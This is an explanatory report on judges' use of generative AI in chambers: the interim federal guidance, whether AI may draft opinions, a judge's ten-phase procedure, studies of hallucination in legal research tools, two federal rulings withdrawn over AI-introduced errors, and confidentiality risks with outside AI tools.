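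Judges' use of AI in chambers is only one of the issues before the task force, which helps to explain the delay. If the remaining recommendations take the full year, the interim guidance will be more than two years old before the Conference considers a replacement. The Conference could then amend the proposals, send them back or decline to adopt them. By November 2026, officials were moving toward shelving a separate effort to write AI rules for litigation, partly because of disagreement over how to define AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Any binding policy for chambers would also need to define AI.

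## Drafting and deciding: which work may not be delegated to AI

The interim guidance warns against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gives two examples, making decisions and adjudicating cases. Conrad's summary does not define the phrase or mention drafting opinions. The warning plainly covers a judge who asks AI to decide who wins. Whether it also covers a judge who decides the case and then has AI write the opinion depends on whether writing an opinion is a core function.

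### Two readings of the phrase

On a narrow reading, only the outcome, such as who wins or the length of a criminal sentence, is core. AI may help with the work that leads up to the outcome and with putting it into words. On a broad reading, the reasons and their wording are core too, so they must come from the judge and the judge's staff.

Conrad's wording supports the narrow reading, since both of his examples concern deciding. The advice to use extreme caution on novel legal questions also suggests that the guidance doesn't rule out AI for all legal reasoning. But he introduced the examples with "including," which usually signals an incomplete list, so the guidance may treat other functions as core too.

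A better argument for the broad reading is that an opinion's reasoning affects later cases, as well as its outcome. If a judge rejects a contract claim because the plaintiff sued too late, the opinion affects different future cases than if the judge rejects it because no contract existed, although the same side wins either way. An appellate opinion's reasoning can also bind other courts. Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge who co-wrote the Sedona guidelines, said of judges' AI mistakes that "it becomes the law" (ABA Journal, *How do judges use generative AI*).

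Judges disagree about drafting. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that clerks could use AI for research but not to "reason or write for us," adding, "We write the opinions." Another encouraged the use of AI in chambers but had a firm policy against using it to generate orders, opinions or communications. A third had an informal policy that anyone could use AI as long as the arguments had merit and the cases were real, and cared only about "the result being correct." The 13 judges interviewed for the NCSC all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders," but a judge can hold that view and still let AI draft.

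### From a speech to a recommended outcome

The two readings would probably treat eight common tasks as follows:

| Task given to AI | Narrow reading: only the outcome is core | Broad reading: reasons and wording are core too |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or email | Allowed | Allowed |
| Routine scheduling order | Allowed | Allowed if nobody disputes the schedule |
| Procedural history | Allowed | Allowed if chambers checks it |
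| Jury instructions | Allowed | Standard text only |
| Questions for a hearing | Allowed | Allowed alongside the judge's own |
| Ruling drafted after the judge has decided | Allowed | Doubtful, even if the judge supplies the reasons |
| Draft written before the judge has decided | Doubtful | Not allowed |
| Recommended outcome | Not allowed if the judge simply adopts it | Not allowed |

Using AI to draft speeches, emails and similar writing raises no difficulty because they don't affect anyone's case. Goddard, the federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI to draft award nominations. She uploads the criteria and her experiences with the nominee, then edits the draft. Thumma, the Arizona appeals judge, told the ABA Journal that he mostly uses AI for "law-adjacent" work such as articles.

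A routine scheduling order sets dates and usually follows a template. One respondent in the Northwestern survey hoped AI could produce skeleton drafts from the templates chambers used most. But if one side opposes an extension of time, the order resolves a dispute, which the judge should decide before AI drafts anything.

A procedural history recounts what the parties filed and how the court ruled. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for procedural histories, jury instructions and hearing questions. A procedural history needs little legal reasoning, and a clerk can check it against the docket. But omissions are harder to catch than errors. If the history leaves out when a party first raised an argument, the judge may not notice that it came too late.

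Jury instructions are a weak point for the narrow reading. A judge who lets AI write them has not delegated the outcome, since the jury reaches the verdict. But the instructions set out the law that jurors must apply, and a mistake about the burden of proof can get a conviction overturned. Copying a standard instruction into a case is close to clerical work, but choosing between the versions that two parties propose is a ruling on the law.

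Wu reports that Rodriguez sometimes asks AI to suggest questions for a lawyer before a hearing or to find weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. Goddard uses AI similarly in technical cases and calls it a "thought partner," though she says some of its suggestions are junk. Lawyers can answer such questions in open court, but they never see an AI draft. That protection is weaker if the judge looks for flaws in only one side's argument. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up. A judge who does this has little time to check the answer before relying on it.

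Rodriguez also sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Two state judges, Samantha Jessner of Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson of Florida, told Wu they also use AI to help draft rulings. All three said they do not rely on it to decide cases. Patterson finds it faster to add facts and case law to a draft than to start from scratch.

The narrow reading permits all of this. Under the broad reading, whether it is permitted depends largely on the judge's instructions. If the judge tells the tool to deny a motion because the claim was filed two years late, the tool mainly supplies the wording. If the judge tells it only to deny the motion, the tool has to find the reasons, and the judge may sign reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

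When AI writes a draft before the judge has decided, the judge can still reject it and so has not formally delegated the outcome. But a draft opinion that names a winner is still a recommendation. Patterson's court comes close to getting such recommendations on individual legal questions. He said that when asked to analyze the law in the parties' filings, the tool labels something as "good law" or not. In many cases, one such question decides who wins. Whether a judge who reads the tool's analysis has delegated anything depends on how much independent work the judge then does, which nobody outside chambers can see.

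### What the Sedona guidelines allow

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* is clearer about deciding than about drafting. It says that judicial authority belongs only to judicial officers and that generative AI does not exercise judgment or discretion, "two core components of judicial decision-making." For decisions such as pretrial release, it advises "great caution" in using AI as an aid but does not rule it out.

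Their list of permitted uses does not mention having AI write the first draft of an opinion. A cautious judge could read that omission as a prohibition, but at least two of the six authors, Rodriguez and Schlegel, do not seem to. Schlegel has published a procedure for drafting rulings with AI.

### Schlegel's ten phases

Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, set out a ten-phase procedure for using generative AI in a judge's office. He sits on Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, which is a state court despite its name. He describes the guide as one judge's evolving approach, so it has no official force even in Louisiana, though a federal judge could adopt it as a chambers policy. He designed it for appeals but says trial judges can adapt it. The phases are:

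1. Without using AI, the judge reads the briefs and record, identifies the errors the trial court is said to have made, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the analysis. The judge also considers whether the case is suitable for AI.
2. AI prepares a neutral memo on the facts, the arguments and the history of the case, with no conclusions.
3. The judge tests how well the tool has understood the case, for example by asking for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling and then the best counterargument.
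4. Chambers records the tool's errors, including any factual claims that the record does not support.
5. Once the judge has a position, AI writes a first draft.
6. AI revises the draft to match the style of the judge's earlier decisions.
7. AI reviews the draft for doubtful citations, overstatements and missed legal requirements.
8. Chambers runs the citations through a service such as Westlaw or Lexis, and a person checks the draft against the record.
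9. Every month, chambers reviews whether AI saved time and how AI-assisted rulings compare with others.
10. Chambers keeps a library of prompts that worked well. Schlegel recommends this but treats it as optional.

The judge therefore studies the case before AI does anything and takes a position before AI starts drafting. In the sample prompt for the fifth phase, the judge fills in the result and the reasons for it. The procedure satisfies the narrow reading and much of the broad one, although AI still chooses many of the words.

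The procedure has no separate phase for the final decision. The judge settles on a direction in the first phase but may not fix a position until the fifth, after reading the AI memo and the arguments the tool produced. Even a neutral memo can influence a judge through what it leaves out or puts first. A judge who has already read the record is better able to notice this, so the procedure loses much of its value if a busy judge skims the record in the first phase.

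Schlegel adds that judges should not rely on AI to resolve ambiguous legal standards or interpret controlling precedent, which goes further than the interim guidance's advice on novel questions. He also warns that some commercial tools struggled with large records. He therefore focused on narrower tasks, including first drafts of interlocutory rulings, which come before a case's final judgment.

### Writing as part of deciding

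The main objection to AI drafting, even after the judge has decided the case, is that judges often work out what they think by writing. A judge who sets out to explain why the defendant should win may find that the explanation fails at some step and change the result. If AI writes a fluent explanation first, the judge may never notice the problem. In a study by Jaitley and colleagues, one respondent already worried about missing nuances in staff work that they would have caught by doing the work themselves, and thought AI multiplied the risk.

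Rodriguez's test on the Texas voting-rights case, described in *Judging AI*, somewhat supports this objection. After publishing his own findings, he asked an AI platform for findings and conclusions on one free-speech claim. Only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant, and some of the text concerned parties who had already left the case. The parties disagreed about how strictly the court should review the law, and the tool chose the same standard as Rodriguez had. He suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs, who favored that standard, had filed more briefs. If he was right, a judge who checked only the outcome would not have noticed that the tool reached the correct answer for an indefensible reason.

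His second prompt asked only for findings of fact and gave detailed instructions, and the result was much better, with specific and accurate examples from the testimony. But one instruction asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech," which assumes that the law had limited it. This did no harm because he ran the test after the ruling, but before a ruling the same prompt would have told the tool to support one side. Stronger tools are now available, but a better model can also produce a more persuasive argument for a mistaken assumption.

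Schlegel writes in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that AI tends to build an argument for whatever conclusion a question implies. This can help a lawyer who already has a side, but it can strengthen a judge's confirmation bias. He advises judges to begin with issues where they already know the answer, much as Rodriguez drafts with AI only in areas he knows well. Judges who know an area can spot a misstated rule more easily, but they may also be less likely to question a draft that agrees with them.

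### Evidence on anchoring

The Sedona guidelines also warn judges against becoming "anchored" to an AI response. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. In one study of 167 federal magistrate judges, anchoring and framing influenced decisions in ways that could produce errors, according to Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw and CoCounsel. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, lists several other studies that found anchoring and confirmation bias in judges and jurors. These studies examined human judgment without AI, so they make it plausible that an AI draft would anchor a judge, but they do not measure that effect.

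Experiments suggest that wrong AI advice is more likely to mislead people who see it before making their own judgment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. For each case, participants read witness statements that pointed clearly toward guilt or innocence and saw an assessment from a supposed AI system, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Some saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and others saw it afterward. Across this experiment and a second one, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it first.

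This only indirectly supports Schlegel's decision to put human review first. The participants were laypeople who saw a short assessment of guilt, whereas a judge would read a full draft opinion with reasons and citations. Those reasons could make the draft more persuasive or give the judge more chances to find a flaw. Earlier research on AI advice in criminal justice is mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe one experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and seldom changed their own. Those participants had already committed to an answer, and they knew that the program was right only 68% of the time.

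*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, July 2026), the largest study of AI use by working judges, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training in its use, the second received the assistant but only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Opinions by judges with AI access contained more text that appeared to be AI-generated, but there was little evidence of worse writing, and appeals fell slightly.

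These results count against the idea that AI drafting must produce visibly worse opinions. They are much less informative about anchoring, because a judge who follows a plausible but mistaken draft may produce a well-written ruling that nobody appeals. The targeted training also steered judges toward summarizing and improving text and away from having the assistant write whole documents, so the study is not mainly a test of complete AI drafts. Pakistani trial judges have little research or drafting support, whereas most federal judges have law clerks.

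### The comparison with law clerks

The usual reply to these objections also relies on law clerks. Federal judges have long signed opinions that began as a clerk's draft, and a clerk's draft can anchor a judge too. If writing the first draft is a core judicial function, many judges already delegate it to recent law graduates. Schlegel tells judges to treat AI like a first-year clerk and double-check everything. In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez adds that uncritical copying is not unique to AI, since a lazy judge could just as easily copy the winning party's brief.

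The comparison with law clerks is a strong reply to the claim that a judge must personally write every word. If the broad reading required that, it would also rule out the ordinary use of clerks. The comparison works best when the judge has decided the case, gives the reasons and then edits the draft closely. The clerk and the AI tool then do much the same job, and the judge's review matters more than the source of the first draft.

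The comparison with a clerk is weaker when the judge has not yet decided. A good clerk reads the record, talks the case through with the judge and may say that the judge's first instinct is wrong. An AI tool can also argue the other side, but usually only when asked, and Schlegel worries that it tends to support whatever the question implies. A judge can ask a clerk how they reached a conclusion and expect an account of the work they did. An AI tool can also explain its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that answer.

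Clerks also have their own ethics code, which does not apply to software, and a judge can dismiss them. The Code of Conduct expressly allows judges to consult their own staff about a pending case, but it is unclear whether they may consult chatbots. Each clerk works for one judge, or at most a few, so a clerk's habits and mistakes mostly affect only one chambers. If hundreds of judges draft with the same few tools, the same slanted summary of a legal test could appear in many courts.

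Clerks also learn from drafting. One judge who was very concerned about AI told Jaitley and colleagues that "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030." If those clerks have had less practice in research and analysis, they will be less able to catch errors in an AI draft, and judges will lose part of the check that makes delegating to clerks safe.

A judge who delegates work to a clerk may also be delegating it to AI, because the clerk may use it. A judge who trusts a clerk's draft assumes that the clerk has read the record and the cases. If AI did that reading, the judge is relying on work that nobody in chambers has done. This apparently happened with parts of the two rulings withdrawn in 2025, one of which was an early draft that had skipped the usual review, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

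## Legal research and document review: the duty to check AI output

Legal research and document review were the uses of AI that judges most often reported to Jaitley and colleagues. Unchecked output from either task can put a false statement into a ruling, even though neither leaves a decision to AI. The interim guidance recommends checking all of this output. Checking may take a law clerk a minute if it means looking up a case, or days if it means finding what a summary of a trial left out.

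### What the guidance recommends

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes a recommendation to "review and independently verify" all AI output. This includes a list of cases from a Westlaw AI feature as well as an answer from ChatGPT. Independent verification presumably means checking the output against the opinion or transcript itself, since asking the same tool whether it was right would not be independent. It is less clear whether a second AI tool could do the checking.

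The guidance also recommends extreme caution, "especially" when AI helps with novel legal questions, which implies some caution on settled ones too. A question is novel if no court has answered it, or at least none whose decisions bind the judge. On such a question, a research tool that looks for the closest material may present a similar case as the answer. The judge may not know the question is novel until the research is done, and a confident answer with citations makes the law look settled, so a conventional search is worth running before anyone relies on that answer.

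Under the guidance, judges and staff remain accountable for all work done with AI. A judge therefore cannot blame a clerk or a software vendor for a false citation in a signed opinion. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, the Sedona guidelines, bases judges' duty to check AI output on their responsibility for whatever is issued in their name.

The wording of these provisions comes from Conrad's summary. Neals, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, quoted two sentences from the memo on the guidance's purpose and temporary status (Neals, 2025). Those sentences nearly match Conrad's description, which suggests that he kept close to the original text.

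The Sedona guidelines' condition that a research tool be "trained on" reputable legal authorities is imprecise. Legal research products typically combine a general language model, trained on all kinds of text, with a search of a legal database, so a literal reading might exclude them. The condition is evidently meant to favor tools that take their answers from real statutes and cases. Users must still check the output of these tools. The guidelines require users to remember that even these tools make errors, and note that no known tool had fully solved hallucination by February 2025.

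### Three checks on one citation

An AI tool can cite an authority that does not exist, which *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) calls "fabrication," or a real one that does not support the proposition it is cited for, which the paper calls "misrepresentation." It can also attribute an invented quotation to a real case, so quotations need a separate check.

Suppose a creditor misses the deadline to object to the cancellation of a bankrupt person's debts, and a clerk asks an AI tool whether the court may still consider the objection. The tool answers that the deadline is jurisdictional, meaning the court has no power to hear a late objection whatever the parties did. It cites *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443 (2004), with a quotation.

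To confirm that the case exists, the clerk opens volume 540 of the Supreme Court's reports to page 443 and finds a 2004 decision with that name, so the citation passes this check.

The clerk then searches the opinion for the quoted words. The quotation is false if they are missing, but even if they appear, the clerk still has to check whose view they express. Kontrick, the debtor, had argued that the deadline was jurisdictional, and a court usually describes an argument before rejecting it, so an exact quotation from that description could still mislead.

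A judge would learn only by reading the opinion that it does not support the tool's answer. The Court held that the deadline was not jurisdictional and that Kontrick had lost the right to rely on it by raising it too late. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford cite the case for the same point about bankruptcy deadlines. A ruling based on the tool's answer would have cited a real case for the opposite of its holding.

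Even if AI output describes a holding correctly, the case may not support the point it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on matters such as jurisdiction, date and the stage of the case. For example, a later court may have overruled the decision, or the decision may come from a state whose law does not apply.

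### What a legal database fixes

Most database-linked tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a document collection for passages related to the question, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The vendor can compare each citation with its own index, so the tool is much less likely to invent a case.

The database can confirm that a case exists. It helps less with quotations, because the model can still change the words of a passage it retrieves. It helps least in ensuring that the case supports the answer's claim, because the search may find the wrong passage or the answer may misstate what the passage means.

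LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* repeats an example from the Stanford study in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender reported similar problems with the AI features in Westlaw and Lexis. Such a tool might answer a question about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity by saying that the state's courts are split and citing a case that does not say so.

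A real case cited for a proposition it does not support is also harder to notice than an invented case. *Is this Citation on Point?* points out that such a case, if it is on the right topic, often shares the proposition's vocabulary and even its facts. A clerk who finds that every link opens a real opinion on the right subject may stop reading the opinions.

### How often research tools are wrong

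The newest study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight experimental systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported or contradicted statement in 8% of its civil code answers and 20% of its data protection answers. The worst system on each body of law did so in nearly half of its answers.

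Error rates look much lower when counted by statement rather than by answer. Only 1.5% of the best system's statements on data protection were wrong, but its average answer contained about 18 statements, and one answer in five contained an error. A judge who finds a tool right in almost every sentence may therefore still be relying on a flawed answer. Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions with a false premise. For example, a clerk who asks why a deadline is jurisdictional, when it is not, is more likely to be misled than one who asks whether it is.

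That study covered neither American law nor commercial products, but *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance statutes. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered "yes" too often, and Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key. Many of the wrong answers cited real law. When asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly named 20 states, in some cases because it misread statutes on child support.

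These scores probably understate how well the two products perform in ordinary research. Surveys of all 50 states are unusually hard, and Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query forced Afane and colleagues to cut background from their questions. The answer key, compiled by government lawyers, also had gaps. They corrected it fully only for STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and STARA's score rose from 83% to 92%.

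Vals AI's *VLAIR* used questions closer to a law clerk's daily work. In July 2025 it tested three specialized legal products and ChatGPT on about 200 questions about federal and state law. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the AI products, partly because the lawyers' answers were shorter.

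Vendors chose to take part in that test and could withdraw before publication, so the results may favor products that did well. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent.

Older, worse figures still circulate. Stanford HAI reported that general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries in an early study. In the 2024 Stanford test of legal products, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. These product results are outdated because, as LLRX pointed out, the test came before Lexis released Protégé and Westlaw released CoCounsel in 2025.

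None of these tests measured CoCounsel or Westlaw's Deep Research, both of which judges reported using, on ordinary case-law questions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks. A judge will probably not find a current error rate for the tool used in chambers, and so has little basis for checking only a sample of its answers.

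### Using AI to check citations

Some judges use AI for part of the checking. Goddard, the magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she and her clerks use AI to look for hallucinated cases before they issue an order. Rodriguez's chambers has used Clearbrief, a program that works inside Microsoft Word and scores how well a cited source supports each sentence.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. GPT-5, working through each excerpt in several steps, caught 84.4% of the errors. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. All five models had trouble with subtle errors, so a human reader still has to check for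 them. Newer models may do better, but a checking tool's failure to find an error is still weak evidence that a case supports the proposition it is cited for.

Judges who check only their own chambers' AI output would also miss errors in the parties' filings. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. In Georgia, a state appeals court overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, according to the ABA Journal. One federal judge with thousands of pending cases told Jaitley and colleagues that invented cases in lawyers' briefs would probably go unnoticed unless the other side pointed them out. Clerks should therefore check citations they copy from briefs as carefully as citations from a chatbot.

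### Why a summary is harder to check

A clerk can check a citation by looking it up. To check a summary of a long deposition, a reviewer has to confirm that the testimony supports each statement and also look for important testimony the summary left out, with nothing in the summary to show where it is. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent in AI summaries and proposes helping human reviewers find both unsupported claims and omissions.

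One judge in the Northwestern survey had heard from a colleague about an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. The secondhand account does not identify the tool. An invented witness is fairly easy to catch by comparing the summary with the witness list. That check would not reveal whether the tool had attributed one witness's answer to another or left out a witness's admission of uncertainty.

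*Judging AI* describes Rodriguez's test on the record of the Texas voting-rights trial. The record held nearly 1,000 exhibits and a transcript with testimony from about 80 witnesses. Rodriguez's chambers compared summaries from the document-review platform, Merlin, with summaries by his staff. One topic was curbside voting, in which election workers bring a ballot or voting machine out to a voter who cannot enter the polling place.

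Merlin answered within seconds and drew on several witnesses. The intern's summary was shorter and more focused, but the comparison was uneven because Rodriguez had asked the intern to cover only one witness on one day. He found the intern's version more useful for pasting into a draft opinion and used Merlin's as a starting point for finding evidence.

The two summaries, which Rodriguez printed in full, also differ in ways that a quick check would miss. The intern wrote that the process could take 45 minutes or more and that a private helper had to sign an oath under the election law at issue. Merlin's summary omitted both facts but included a statement that curbside voting "is considered to be on par" with indoor voting for security, citing six lines of one deposition. A reader who clicked the link would find support for the statement but might not notice that the summary presented one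 person's testimony as a general view.

Merlin's links to the transcript make unsupported statements much easier to find, but they do not help with omissions, because a missing fact has no link. A full check requires reading the record. Rodriguez cites the usual estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal summarizes about 25 pages of deposition testimony an hour. At that rate, summarizing the trial's 5,000 pages of transcript would take 200 hours, and his own staff worked much more slowly. If chambers had to do all that work again, the AI summary would save no time.

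A sensible check therefore depends on how chambers will use the summary. If it serves only to locate testimony, reading the linked passages before citing them is probably enough. If its statements will become findings of fact, each one needs support in the record, and someone has to look for contrary testimony. The parties' briefs help, since each side has a strong reason to point out the evidence in its favor. A judge who sat through the trial may also notice a gap that an appeals judge, who has only the paper record, would miss.

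### The rulings that Neals and Wingate withdrew

In the summer of 2025, most of these kinds of errors appeared in rulings by two federal trial judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi. That October, both judges explained in letters to Conrad how the errors had happened.

Neals's case was a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. On June 30 his court issued an opinion refusing to dismiss it. The ABA Journal reported that a lawyer for the company wrote to the court on July 22 to point out errors, but that the company did not ask Neals to reconsider the result. According to the letter that Grassley (2025) later sent Neals, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they were not alleged to have made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and misreported dismissals in other cases as refusals to dismiss.

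A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case. Neals wrote that the intern did so without permission or disclosure, violating the rules of both his chambers and the law school. His chambers normally put every draft opinion through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the clerks verified. An early draft of this opinion skipped that review and went onto the public docket by mistake.

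Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23 and issued a new one on August 19 that again refused to dismiss the case. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one, but Neals pointed to a footnote that did. He also replaced his unwritten ban on generative AI in research and drafting with a written one for all clerks and interns, and strengthened the review process.

Wingate's ruling, a temporary restraining order of July 20, paused a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Grassley (2025) told Wingate in a separate letter that the order had named people and organizations that were not parties, misquoted the statute and made factual claims that the record did not support. It also relied on declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from four people who did not appear anywhere in the case. Our Tupelo, a local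 news site, reported that the order also cited a nonexistent case.

Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft of an order went onto the docket without the usual review and citation check. Wingate replaced it on July 23. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and chambers prints each cited case from Westlaw and attaches it to the final draft.

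Printing the cases would expose any that do not exist, but it would expose a false quotation or a misreported outcome only if someone checked the printout against the draft. It would not catch most of the errors in Wingate's own order, which concerned the parties, the declarations and the wording of a statute. To catch those, the second clerk would have to check the draft against the docket and the statute as well as the case law.

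The CorMedix errors show even more clearly why checking that cited cases exist is not enough. Grassley's letter does not mention any invented cases in that opinion, so a clerk who checked only that each case was real could have missed the false quotations and the misstated outcomes of the cited cases.

Grassley had asked for the cause of each error, but neither judge went through the errors one by one in his letter. Neither explained who put the unreviewed draft on the docket or whether he had read it himself. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight," and Neals called the release "human error." Those descriptions are fair, but they give little information about what would prevent the release of another unchecked draft.

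### What the dates show about the guidance

| Date in 2025 | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Faulty opinion issued | |
| July 20 | | Faulty order issued |
| July 22 | Company's lawyer reports errors | Defendants raise errors |
| July 23 | Opinion withdrawn | Order replaced |
| July 31 | Interim guidance goes to all courts | Interim guidance goes to all courts |
| August 1 | | Wingate calls the errors "clerical" |
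| August 19 | New opinion issued | |
| October 20–21 | Neals explains | Wingate explains |

Both judges had withdrawn their faulty rulings eight days before the guidance went out on July 31, so neither judge ignored it, and the two cases are not evidence that it failed.

There is some reason to doubt that the guidance would have prevented the errors. Both chambers already had a practice of checking drafts, so advice to verify would have added little, and Neals had a ban on generative AI that was stricter than anything in the guidance. Both chambers lacked a step that kept unchecked drafts off the docket, such as a rule that nobody may file an opinion until a named person has signed off on the citations and the judge has approved the final version.

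One day after the reminder about accountability, Wingate called the errors "clerical" and wrote in an order that no further explanation was warranted. He later told Conrad that he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning. A month after that order, his court ordered a lawyer in another of his cases to explain under oath how AI had put nonexistent authorities into a brief. Senator Grassley asked how the two situations differed, and Wingate did not answer directly. Although a judge can order a lawyer to explain a false citation, these two judges gave their full accounts only after Grassley asked.

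## Approved tools and confidential court material

A law clerk who asks a chatbot to summarize a sealed filing may be giving a confidential document to an outside company, and checking the summary for errors does not prevent that. Courts can reduce the risk by controlling which AI tools people use and what information they enter. The interim guidance gave federal courts only advice on both points.

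### Local approval under the interim guidance

Conrad's letter for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts mentions the guidance's advice on procurement and on the "confidentiality and security of Judiciary data" but gives no details. The letter does not say whether any AI tool may receive a sealed document, or what security a court should demand from a vendor.

Conrad wrote in the letter that the guidance encourages courts to consider defining the permitted tasks for "locally approved AI tools." This wording implies that courts approve the tools themselves, and that approving a tool is a separate step from deciding what people may do with it. For example, a court could approve Copilot for emails and meeting notes but not for case documents.

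Conrad's summary does not establish that a tool needs approval before use. In a court that has approved no tools, one judge might conclude that all AI tools are prohibited, and another that each judge is free to choose. Officials also have reasons to approve tools slowly, including the guidance's reminder that they are accountable for AI use they approve. Paul Drutz-Hannahs, the AO's AI pilot lead, said in FedScoop's *U.S. court system eyeing AI use cases for access to justice* (2025) that the judiciary tolerated less risk than private industry and perhaps less than executive agencies.

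### What it means to have a tool

A statement that judges "have access" to an AI tool can mean at least five things:

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Someone in chambers can reach it | The free version of ChatGPT on a personal phone |
| Purchased | A judiciary contract covers it | Lexis+ AI, as an option in a national contract |
| Enabled | An administrator has switched it on for that user | CoCounsel during a trial in one judge's chambers |
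| Approved | Someone with authority has cleared it for court work | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in New York's state courts |
| Not forbidden | No rule that applies to the user bars it | A chatbot in a court with no AI policy |

LexisNexis announced a seven-year contract, one of the judiciary's two big research contracts, that gives every federal judge and judicial employee unlimited use of its research content. For Lexis+ AI, its generative product, the contract gives the judiciary only "the ability to enable access," so the contract alone does not show that judges can use it. Legal IT Insider's *ICYMI*, which dates the award to 2024, nevertheless reported that the judiciary "now has access" to the tool.

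The AO's contract with Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, led to a similar misreading. The company's announcement of April 9, 2025, *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel*, says the agreement "provides options" for more than 25,000 people in the judiciary to use those products. Legal IT Insider's *Thomson Reuters signs multi-year contract to provide US Federal Courts* took this to mean that the courts "will now be using" the company's generative AI. Having the option does not show that the courts used it, and eleven months after the announcement a judicial committee was still considering whether to turn such features on.

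A useful rule also has to specify which kinds of material each approved tool may be used for. A chatbot that is fine for drafting a retirement speech may be unsuitable for work on a sealed motion.

### A sealed filing, a draft opinion and a public brief

A clerk might want to summarize three documents: a sealed filing that names a defendant who is secretly helping prosecutors, a draft opinion in a case between two companies, and a brief from the public docket. The clerk could use a consumer chatbot, a research database that the judiciary has under contract, or a closed system that the courts run.

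A consumer chatbot is the worst place for a sealed filing about a cooperating defendant. A leak could put the defendant in danger, and the judiciary has asked the Federal Judicial Center to repeat a 2016 study of harm to cooperators. Changing the chatbot's settings helps only a little. Ho and Martin (2026) point out in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that when a user switches off training, the company can still keep data for human review of abuse or for personalizing the account. The company can also change its terms later. Yet a federal clerk who pasted in the filing might break no national rule on AI, and the Code of Conduct does not clearly forbid doing so for an official purpose, though the order sealing the document might.

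The draft opinion contains none of the parties' secrets, but it reveals who is going to win. The draft and the questions that the judge or clerk types also show how the judge is thinking. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company that is a party to a case could read the judge's prompts and adjust its litigation strategy. That would be a serious breach of trust, and they cite no instance of it. But courts hear a growing number of cases involving AI companies, and a judge should not have to rely on a litigant's good behavior.

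A public brief needs much less protection, because the chatbot company could have downloaded it anyway. The clerk's question is the only new information the company receives. "Summarize this" reveals almost nothing, but "find the weakest point in the defendant's argument" may reveal a good deal about where the case is heading.

A research database under contract should be safer than a consumer account because the courts can negotiate the terms, but how much safer depends on what they negotiated. LexisNexis states that Lexis+ AI purges or retains uploaded documents as the customer chooses, so it could delete a sealed filing after use or keep it. Neither company's announcement gives the federal judiciary's terms on retention. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that chambers could use AI to summarize large volumes of material only within Westlaw or Lexis, to avoid spreading court documents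 to the public. That is a sensible precaution compared with using a chatbot, but it relies on contract terms that the judge may never have seen.

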